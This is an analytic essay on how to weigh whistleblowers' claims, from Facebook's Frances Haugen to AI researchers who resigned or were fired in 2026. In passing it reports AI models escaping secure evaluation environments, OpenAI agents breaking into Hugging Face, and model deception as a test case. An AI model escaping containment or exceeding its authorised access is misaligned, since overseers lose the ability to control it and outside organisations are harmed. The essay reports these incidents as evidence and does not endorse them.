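Facebook mainly argued that Haugen had no direct knowledge of the issues she discussed. While she was still testifying, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone tweeted that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram or researched these issues. A Republican senator read the tweet aloud. Lena Pietsch, the company's director of policy communications, added that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives.

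These statements about her job appear to have been accurate, and Haugen told the senators several times that she had not worked on the subject they were asking about. This was a fair reason to doubt her account of why executives made particular decisions, but it gave little reason to doubt what Instagram's researchers had found, because for that she relied on their documents. Samidh Chakrabarti, who founded Facebook's civic integrity team, had spent more than six years at the company, managed many people and led meetings with top executives. In a reply quoted by Vice, he defended her views on regulation and research transparency as worth debating. Nu Wexler, who used to work in Facebook's communications, considered the company's statement about Haugen overkill, according to Slashdot's *Former Facebook Staffers React to Company's Unapologetic Response to Whistleblower*.

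Critics also called the documents stolen, and Haugen did take them without Facebook's permission. American law protects employees who report suspected securities fraud to the SEC, but it less clearly protects those who give company documents to a newspaper. The charge of theft had no bearing on whether the documents were genuine. Facebook disputed what they meant but did not call them forgeries.

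The charge about publicity was largely right too. The day after her television interview, the Washington Free Beacon's *Top Democratic Operative Bill Burton Advising Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) revealed that Burton, a former spokesman for President Obama, and his firm Bryson Gillette were advising her. Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay and a critic of large technology companies, helped pay for the campaign. His organisation Luminate ran her press and government relations in Europe, and he had given $150,000 the year before to Whistleblower Aid, the group that provided her lawyers, according to The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*. Luminate was open about its role, promising in a blog post to "directly support" public debate about her disclosures (Fast Company, 2021).

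The journalist Glenn Greenwald sees the money as evidence of a political cause. In *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, he presents Haugen as part of an effort to make technology companies suppress speech that powerful people dislike. He quotes her statement to the New York Times that, because of her Bitcoin wealth, she needed help from Omidyar's groups "only for travel and similar expenses", but notes that donors, including those groups, were paying the firm behind her media strategy.

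Greenwald had good reason to examine Haugen's policy proposals, since both she and the donors wanted regulation. But senators from both parties appeared to support her calls for it, according to Good Morning America (2021), so the cause looks less partisan than Burton's career suggests. Reason's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026) reports that she was still arguing in 2026 that the danger lay in how companies design their platforms rather than in bad speech, which would be an odd position if her real aim were censorship.

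The timing also limits what donors could have influenced. By the Free Beacon's account, Haugen had been passing documents to the Journal for ten months when she went public, and Facebook's employees had written those documents for their own purposes. Donors could help her reach more people and might have influenced which findings she emphasised, but they could not have influenced what the researchers wrote. Critics later objected to the publicity help that Jacob Coxon received, though he had no comparable set of documents that they could read instead.

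### What happened to her claims

No court has judged Haugen's testimony as a whole. The child-safety cases against Meta came closest, and they drew on much more evidence than hers.

New Mexico won judgments totalling $942 million in a case about Meta's protections for minors, and the court ordered new safeguards (Schuettler, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, 2026). In August 2026 nearly every other American state took the company to trial over accusations that it knew its apps were addictive and hid the findings. Another insider testified there that Meta "knew and did nothing", according to *Meta 'knew and did nothing,' whistleblower reveals in child safety trial* (Euronews, 2026). Days into the trial, Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several other jurisdictions up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*,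 2026).

A settlement proves less than a verdict, because a company may pay to avoid the risk of losing. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the law professor James Speta, who attributes Meta's decision to settle to mounting lawsuits, recent defeats in New Mexico and Los Angeles, and angry parents. The terms are more informative than the money. Meta agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day, hide "likes" from them, offer them a feed without algorithmic personalisation, and give an independent auditor wide access to information. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta director and whistleblower, pointed out in *Statement on Meta's Landmark Settlement with the US Government* (2026) that the company had consistently disputed that its design choices contributed to harm, yet had now accepted binding restrictions on many of them. The restrictions fit what Haugen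 said about design, though accepting them isn't an admission.

Some allegations close to hers were less successful in court. In September 2026 another New Mexico jury found that Facebook had deceived users about privacy, mostly in connection with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data from about 87 million profiles. A different whistleblower, Christopher Wylie, did more than Haugen to expose that scandal. The state also claimed that Facebook favoured certain accounts and let harmful posts spread, which overlapped with Haugen's disclosures. According to Schuettler, the jury decided that the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. But Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that the jury identified 26 wilful lies, including some about hate speech and misinformation. Both accounts could be right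 if the jurors accepted some of the state's examples and rejected others. At the least, the state did not win everything it asked for on this point.

None of these cases decided whether Facebook had misled its investors, as Haugen told the SEC, or how much its ranking system polarises people, and no court can rule that a company is morally bankrupt.

### What a leaked document can settle

Facebook's better reply to Haugen was about the documents. Next TV's *Facebook Calls '60 Minutes' Whistleblower Piece 'Misleading'* (2021) quotes Pietsch as saying that 60 Minutes had "used select company materials to tell a misleading story".

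According to the best-known slide in the files, Instagram made body image issues worse "for one in three teen girls". Facebook answered that the figure covered only girls who already said they had such issues, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in the study, more of the girls with the problem thought Instagram made it better than thought it made it worse. The correction was fair and narrowed the finding, but Facebook still agreed that its own researchers had found harm to some girls. People could now argue about the study without having an opinion of Haugen.

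A leaker's selection of documents is harder to correct. If two companies have each carried out 1,000 internal studies, with alarming findings in 50 at one company and 500 at the other, a leaker who copies only the twenty worst will have a similar set from either. Those studies can prove that the company had a particular finding on a particular date, regardless of who chose them or why, but not how common such findings were or whether managers usually acted on them. To learn that, readers have to trust the leaker's selection or see the rest of the files, which is one reason lawsuits that force a company to hand over its records can establish more than a leak.

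A leaker's motive therefore matters most when she generalises. If an ideologue and a neutral clerk photographed the same slide, their photographs would be equally good evidence of what it contains. But if either concluded that the company always puts profit before safety, listeners would want to know what she had left out. Haugen and Horwitz had to work together to figure out how their documents were connected, and people with different expectations might have connected them differently.

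### Peiter Zatko, Sarah Wynn-Williams and Attaullah Baig

Facebook said Haugen was too junior to know much. That charge is hard to make against senior staff, so companies tend to accuse them of having been bad at their jobs.

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, ran security at Twitter until the company fired him in January 2022. That summer he accused it of misleading regulators about serious weaknesses, giving too many employees access to sensitive systems, and employing an agent of the Indian government. Parag Agrawal, the chief executive, replied that Twitter had fired Zatko for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies. Two weeks before the allegations became public, a jury had convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. The verdict made foreign infiltration of the company more believable, but it was not evidence that Twitter had employed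 an Indian agent. Elon Musk cited Zatko's allegations while trying to get out of an agreement to buy Twitter, but he completed the purchase in October before a trial could test them.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy, published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. She alleged that the company had worked with Chinese officials on censorship tools in the hope of entering the Chinese market. Meta said it had fired her in 2017 for poor performance and "toxic behavior", and that anti-Facebook activists had since paid her. Burton's firm also promoted her book, according to an email described in the Washington Free Beacon's *Top Dem Operative Bill Burton Behind PR Campaign for Facebook Whistleblower*. An author gains from publicity, but the New York Times had reported in 2016 that Facebook had built a censorship tool with China in mind. Meta acknowledged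 its past interest in China but disputed her wider claims. An arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement, but did not decide whether the book was accurate.

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that managers had retaliated against him for raising the problem. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his lawsuit part of a "familiar playbook". The Department of Labor had already rejected his retaliation complaint. That decision counts against his explanation of why he lost his job, but the department had not tested WhatsApp's security. His claim about engineers' access could be checked against access logs, whatever his managers thought of him.

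Any of these three people may have performed poorly. But a company may also describe an employee that way because they keep objecting, so an outsider would need performance reviews from before the first complaint to tell whether the poor performance or the complaints came first. The companies could also reasonably point out that security chiefs have another motive, which is to protect their own records by blaming someone else for flaws that weren't fixed.

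A large body of company documents supported Wigand's and Haugen's main claims, which have held up best. Zatko and Baig made specific allegations that company records could settle, but no outsider has published enough of those records to settle them. Five well-known cases can't show how often whistleblowers are right, but they suggest that personal attacks matter less once the public can read what the company wrote.

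### AI insiders and the missing documents

Most AI insiders have offered judgements and forecasts with few documents to support them. When Jan Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat at OpenAI, he published no figures for the computing power his team had requested and received, so readers had little besides Leike himself to judge the remark by.

In the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, by contrast, nobody needed to trust a former employee to know that the clause about vested shares existed, because Vox had obtained the company's paperwork.

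Similar documents could settle other reports by AI insiders and narrow disputes about their judgements. Test records would show whether a team skipped an evaluation, and minutes might show how often managers overruled it. Forecasts are harder to check, because the tobacco and Facebook papers described harm that researchers had already measured in smokers and teenagers. A leaked memo in which an AI company's scientists put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent would prove that they believed it and that their managers had been told, but outsiders would still have to work out whether the scientists were right.

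## The charge of ideology against effective altruists and "doomers"

AI insiders seldom have documents to publish, so critics often ask where their beliefs came from. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it became common to answer that insiders belonged to a movement that had already decided AI was deadly. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators concluded that the movement had tried to halt a company it feared. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, described effective altruism as the directors' religion.

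Later evidence doesn't fit this story well. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not driven their decision. Toner said that year that Altman had withheld information from the board, and that it had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Readers can ask whether anyone told the board about ChatGPT in advance, even if they find Toner's views on AI absurd.

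AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that by November 2026 critics were accusing the movement as a whole of cult-like behaviour and alarmism.

### The argument and its premises

Applied to an insider's warning, the charge of ideology is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The speaker believed that AI was likely to be catastrophic before taking the job.
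2. Nothing the speaker could have seen in the job would have changed that belief.
3. So the warning adds no evidence that the danger is real.

Critics can often document when a belief began, but it is much harder to show what the speaker would have believed if the evidence had been different. A geologist who expected an earthquake before she installed her instruments may still read them correctly, yet critics tend to treat an early belief as proof of a closed mind. A warning from someone whose mind was completely closed would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the sincere zealot's warning was close to that, at 1.12.

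The ideology is mostly longtermism, a branch of effective altruism. Longtermists argue that averting a catastrophe that would prevent future generations from existing matters more than almost anything else, because so many people could live in the future. Many of them also accept the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claims that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, would lead the system to seize resources and remove whatever got in its way. Anyone can look for flaws in these public arguments without knowing who else believes them. Someone who rejects longtermism can still worry about Evan Hubinger's forecast of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, because that threatens people who are alive now.

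### What Jacob Coxon wrote

Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He announced his departure in seven posts on X, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes several of them. Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He thought the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

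Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon complained the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure around it. The posts did not accuse either company of faking that work.

His first post had over 110 million views by the next day (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026), over 150 million the day after that (Forlini, 2026), and 169 million by 13 September. The blogger paddo compares this with about 6 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

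### Ben Goertzel's case against Coxon

Ben Goertzel made the fullest statement of the ideology charge a week later. He has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, so he has his own beliefs to defend. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says he at first largely accepted the story of a programmer who reconsidered his work and became frightened. He came to see Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had made up his mind before entering the industry and had timed his departure.

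Goertzel says Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and does not call him incompetent, noting that he won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and studied mathematics at Cambridge. His evidence concerns what Coxon did before working on AI. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective-altruist funds. In 2022, according to Goertzel, Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of the Good Ventures Foundation. The foundation belongs to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose money also supports Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), effective altruism's largest funder.

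The fellowship is weak evidence. Plenty of colleges take money from donors whose views their fellows don't share.

The scholarship would be better evidence if Coxon received it. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* records about $4.83 million in awards from the programme in February 2022, but lists the recipient only as "Scholarship (Various)". Goertzel's source for the award to Coxon is the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities and says it took the figure from the foundation's filings. He calls the exact sum "online gossip". American private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, so Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year from July 2022, or the return for the year before, should settle the matter.

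Open Philanthropy offered this money mainly for graduate study, to people who wanted "careers that help improve the long-term future". A recipient in 2022 would therefore probably have shared some of the movement's concerns before joining OpenAI, as the argument's first premise requires. The award would not show that anyone paid him to resign four years later.

### How much an earlier belief matters

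Goertzel has a point about the conversion story, because a listener who believes it will overestimate the evidence Coxon saw at the companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Coxon gave an AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance before he joined OpenAI and a 30 percent chance when he left Anthropic. His odds would have risen from 1:9 to 3:7, so the evidence he saw in between would have a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. If he was already at 30 percent when he started, the ratio is 1. Listeners learn more about a company from how much an insider's belief changed there than from how worried the insider was at the end.

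Even an unchanged estimate can be informative. If the companies had strong private reasons for confidence, such as a proven method for controlling systems more capable than people, an open-minded employee who learned of them should have become less worried. An employee whose estimate was still 30 percent on leaving probably saw no such evidence. Coxon, as a pretraining researcher, may simply not have been shown it, but Hubinger, who would know, wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

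A belief that Coxon held all along also can't explain why he resigned in September 2026 and not in 2023. Goertzel answers that Coxon timed his exit for effect, citing the career advice of 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist organisation that has encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change the companies from within. But many people who followed that advice are still in their jobs. If taking the job, keeping it and publicly leaving it all count as following the advice, the advice doesn't explain why a person does one rather than another. Coxon's own explanation, that the companies were behaving irresponsibly, at least refers to conduct that could have been different.

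### "Orchestrated"

Goertzel calls the announcement part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that the resignation itself was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Sacks also claims that large AI companies gain from public fear, but that is a charge of competitive positioning and needs different evidence.

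Coxon clearly planned some of the publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, by paddo's count. This looks like an ordinary embargo, in which a newspaper receives a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups that morning and asked them to spread his posts. Lambert calls this normal practice and describes it as "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign.

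Friends can arrange the first few shares, but that doesn't explain 169 million views. The same groups would presumably have been glad to make Leike or Sharma famous too. Lambert attributes the difference to the audience. He argues that more people outside the industry had begun to care about AI as the stakes rose during 2026, with events such as the attack on the company Hugging Face and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. In paddo's view, the posts spread because people still working at the companies confirmed them. Both are plausible explanations that don't require a coordinated campaign.

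In an intelligence case, control would mean that someone else decided Coxon should resign or told him what to say, and none of the known planning shows this.

Coxon's account of the help he received is a more serious problem. He told Fox News that no third parties were involved, but the online publication Pirate Wires later reported work by a public relations firm called DEY. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), published on the conservative site RedState, presented that report as contradicting his denial. Whether it did depends on when the firm started, who hired it and exactly what Fox asked. A flat denial was false if the firm helped plan the release, but if it began booking interviews after the posts had spread, Coxon could truthfully have said that nobody else had a hand in his resignation.

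A false denial would count against Coxon's honesty. Frances Haugen's critics also objected to her publicists, but one of the publicists' funders had openly announced its role. If reading about DEY lowered a listener's confidence in Coxon's sincerity from 90 percent to 50 percent, their estimate of the danger after the warning would fall from about 21 percent to 15 percent, based on the invented figures used earlier for an ordinary insider.

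That reduction applies only to claims that rest on Coxon's word. It has no bearing on whether AI systems can break into company networks, and very little on what his colleagues believe, because some of them have stated their own views.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct". Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was less specific, saying that the time called for "extreme caution".

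Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In a blander official statement, the company referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

Coxon had reported that people at the companies fear what they are building and tone this down for the press. These replies largely confirm that the fear is real. Hubinger may be wrong about extinction, and he may have reached his view for ideological reasons, but his statement is still strong evidence that he believes it. It is less clear how many others agree. Lambert says only that they are a substantial group and may not be a majority.

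The replies are much weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because colleagues from one community are not independent witnesses. Before joining Anthropic, Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Goertzel places on the movement's harder-line wing. The critic Émile Torres goes further in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), calling the company "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the first effective altruists. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said she does not identify with the term, though her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. If Coxon, Hubinger and Dario Amodei all learned to fear AI from the same essays and conversations, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the arguments in those essays.

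Marks, however, also pointed to evidence from outside that circle. AI models from several developers had recently "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into real companies without instructions to do so. Nolan notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents. People with no ties to effective altruism can judge for themselves how alarming these break-ins are. They show that developers can't yet reliably contain their systems during tests. The claim that the same failure in a far more capable system could kill everyone still rests on argument.

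Amodei's agreement with Coxon was also limited. In an essay published the day before he spoke to CNN, he proposed pacing AI development but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had raised the possibility of banning such progress. The two men have similar fears and come from what Torres and Goertzel regard as the same movement, yet Amodei runs the company and Coxon left it. Shared ideology may explain why both think AI is dangerous, but it can't explain Coxon's judgement that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly, since Hubinger shares the fear and believes that the company is "trying its best".

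A better objection to that judgement is that Coxon had little time at Anthropic to form it, though he knew OpenAI much better. Goertzel notes that reports of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. The Daily Caller, which paddo cites, reported that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most.

### Who joins and who stays

Ideology also influences who works at these companies. People who think AI will transform the world, for better or worse, have a stronger reason to apply than people who think it is a passing fad. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, so they presumably attracted applicants with similar worries. A high level of concern among the company's staff is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the same level among randomly chosen computer scientists.

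The people who stay are a selected group too. A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, 200 alarmed about AI and 800 calm. Each year a quarter of the alarmed employees and 5 percent of the calm ones resign, and the company hires nobody. After four years, about 63 alarmed and 652 calm employees remain. The alarmed share has fallen from 20 percent to 9, although nobody has changed their mind and the technology may be no safer. An executive who cited how calm long-serving staff are would be relying on selection as much as a campaigner who cited how alarmed new recruits are.

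If alarmed employees left first, senior staff, who have usually been there longest, should be calmer than junior staff, but Marks says they are more worried. They may be more worried because they have seen more, which would make their concern good evidence. But the founders were worried before Anthropic existed, and that would produce the same pattern even if the company's private information were entirely reassuring. Separating the two explanations would require comparing what the same people thought when they joined with what they think now.

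Lambert believes that Coxon is sincere and objects to the attempts to discredit him through personal details. But he finds many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, out of touch, and says his friends elsewhere agree that these employees work with "a religious energy". He thinks living in such surroundings distorts anyone's understanding of technical progress. Goertzel thinks Coxon brought his beliefs to the job, but on Lambert's account the job itself can produce or strengthen them. That would make even a real change of mind less persuasive, since an employee may be responding to colleagues and not to evidence.

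The charge of ideology explains why people are mistaken, so it depends on a separate argument that they are. Lambert does offer one. He argues that warnings like Coxon's assume AI systems will improve themselves ever faster, and that this underrates how much human decisions and the allocation of resources slow the work down. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and biological risks seriously. Readers can assess that argument without knowing anything about Anthropic's culture. Lambert also concedes that many of the researchers he criticises bet on AI early and have been "right again and again" about its abilities, better than he could have guessed. That record doesn't prove their next forecast, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that their beliefs have nothing to do with the facts.

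### How to tell whether a believer updates

The argument depends most on its second premise, that nothing could have changed the speaker's mind, and critics have offered the least evidence for it. Coxon's posts are weak evidence against it. He described the two companies differently and credited Anthropic's staff with understanding the stakes, a distinction that someone with a completely fixed belief would have had no need to make. The evidence is weak because he still condemned both companies.

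Dated estimates would be more useful. If Coxon wrote down in 2023 how likely he thought a catastrophe was, or e-mailed a friend about it, he could publish that note or e-mail beside his current estimate and explain why his estimate changed.

Insiders could also say in advance how a test result would change their estimates. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She is about to test whether a new model will deceive its operators, and she thinks there is a 25 percent chance that it will. If deception would raise her estimate to 50 percent, then honest behavior must lower it to 10 percent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current one (0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20). If the model behaves honestly and she stays at 20 percent, either she did not mean what she said about the test or her belief doesn't respond to the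 result. A researcher whose estimate rises after bad results but never falls after good ones fits the critics' description of a closed mind.

Some people whom critics call doomers do revise their forecasts in public. Coxon told Time that he was inspired by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. By the end of that year, when progress seemed slower than it had expected, the group had moved to later, less alarming dates. A critic could fairly answer that the group changed its mind about when dangerous systems would arrive but not about how dangerous they would be, which is harder to test before the systems exist.

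## The charge of grievance against fired and departing researchers

A fixed ideology can't explain why a researcher who praises her employer in spring calls it reckless in autumn. If the company dismissed her in the summer, critics have a simpler explanation, which is that she wants to get even. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The employer harmed the speaker.
2. Harmed people want to hurt back.
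3. That wish makes them more likely to say things that are false or inflated.
4. So the warning deserves less weight.

The charge of grievance doesn't apply to everyone who leaves. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, said when he left Google that the company had acted very responsibly. Being fired does harm people, and many of them are angry about it. But a former employee who wants to damage a company has reason to lie or exaggerate mainly when the truth isn't damaging enough. Someone who knows something true and damaging doesn't need to make anything up, and a false accusation could bring a defamation suit.

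### Forming a belief and deciding to voice it

Grievance can cause a belief, as it did for the imaginary employee who resented her boss and took late paperwork to mean that nobody had run a safety test. It can also lead someone to voice a belief she already held. Suppose an engineer has thought for two years that her company tests its models too briefly, but kept quiet because she liked her job and was waiting for her shares to vest. Once the company fires her, she has much less to lose by speaking.

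If a fired researcher says her former company's tests are too brief, her reason for speaking now has no bearing on whether they are. Her grievance matters to the truth of the claim only if it led her to believe the claim or to overstate it. Critics who point out that an insider spoke up only after losing her job still have to show that she thought something different before.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

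Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 Gebru was working with the linguist Emily Bender and others on a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from internet text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not meet her conditions she would arrange a date to leave. She also criticised the company's record on diversity in a message to an internal group.

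Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect, and cited that email as conduct unfit for a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that internal reviewers had received a day's notice instead of two weeks.

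Gebru and her co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* before her dismissal, so the dismissal cannot have caused the paper's claims. An academic conference published it in March 2021, and readers can check Dean's complaint about missing research against its references without deciding whether Gebru resigned. A critic could still trace her views to earlier friction with Google over its treatment of women and minorities, since a conflict at work rarely has a clear start. That argument would need evidence of what she thought before the friction began.

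Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about inequality and Gebru's firing. Both accounts may be true, since an employee can break a security rule while collecting evidence of a real wrong. Loyalty to Gebru would explain why Mitchell searched the messages, but it would not affect what they contained.

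### Satrajit Chatterjee and the chip layouts

Satrajit Chatterjee's dispute with Google is easier to judge because it concerned a measurable result. In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their software could arrange the main blocks of a computer chip in under six hours, with layouts at least as good as those of human experts. The software used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score.

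Chatterjee, another Google researcher, led a group that compared the method with stronger alternatives and concluded that it did not beat them. Google refused to publish their paper, saying it did not meet the company's standards, and fired Chatterjee in March 2022, saying only that it had cause. Goldie told the New York Times that Chatterjee had asked to manage the project in 2019, that she and Mirhoseini had turned him down, and that he had since waged a "campaign of misinformation" against them. His lawyer answered that he had simply sought scientific transparency. Chatterjee sued Google over the dismissal.

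If Goldie is right, Chatterjee had a grievance before he wrote any criticism, so it could have influenced his conclusions as well as his decision to speak. But anyone with suitable software can score a chip layout. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, that included the chip-design specialist Andrew Kahng rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released. They compared it with commercial software and with simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Google's method generally performed worse.

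Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not trained the system on other chips first, had given it far less computing power and had stopped its training too early. The San Diego team had already explained that Google had not released the chip data needed to repeat the first stage of training. *Nature* attached a warning to the original paper while it investigated, then kept the paper in print and published an addendum with more detail. Google said that it had used the method in several generations of its own chips, which is good evidence that the method works for Google but not that it beats the alternatives.

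At the end of 2024 the two sides still disagreed, and they had begun to examine each other's interests. Google's researchers pointed out that Igor Markov, a prominent critic, worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. A comparison on the same modern chips, with the practice stage included and equal computing power for every method, would settle the dispute. Chatterjee's critique has at least some independent support, and his feelings about 2019 don't explain the San Diego results.

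### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its team for controlling highly capable AI, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). The details come largely from Aschenbrenner, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI #8*. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its technology, and had later sent it to board members. He said the company reprimanded him for this and later fired him over a planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

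OpenAI denied that it had dismissed Aschenbrenner over his security concerns and disputed his description of its security. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff about the break-in but not the public. The break-in makes Aschenbrenner's worry more credible, but OpenAI pointed out that it happened before he joined, so it is weak evidence about the defences he criticised in his memo.

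Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. TechSpot reports that the company fired her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, and that the decision reportedly had nothing to do with issues she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. Her denial did not itself allege retaliation, but the order of events led others to suspect it. How she treated her colleague would not affect the result of a test of whether ChatGPT could keep adult conversations away from teenagers.

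### Three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how, in July, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

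OpenAI said in a statement that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The company says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

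Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the accusations in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story about a new, less monitorable model design to the news site The Information. Korbak says his job was to communicate with METR, and that OpenAI told him only verbally that it objected to how he had done so. The three also say the company was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along. Balesni had shared material with outside groups while working on an agreement between companies, but says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details.

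Wang says OpenAI complained that she had opened an executive's email. She says that the company gave her access to the account for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported the accidental click within minutes. IT records and the executive's messages should show whether that is true.

More of the company's case emerged later in the month. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. Disappearing messages can help hide a leak, but many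 security-minded people use them for everything, so the setting alone is weak evidence. Whether the three deserved dismissal depends on what they sent. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock says that no law he knows of protects employees who share information with private safety groups. That affects what a court might award the researchers, but it has no bearing on whether their warnings are true.

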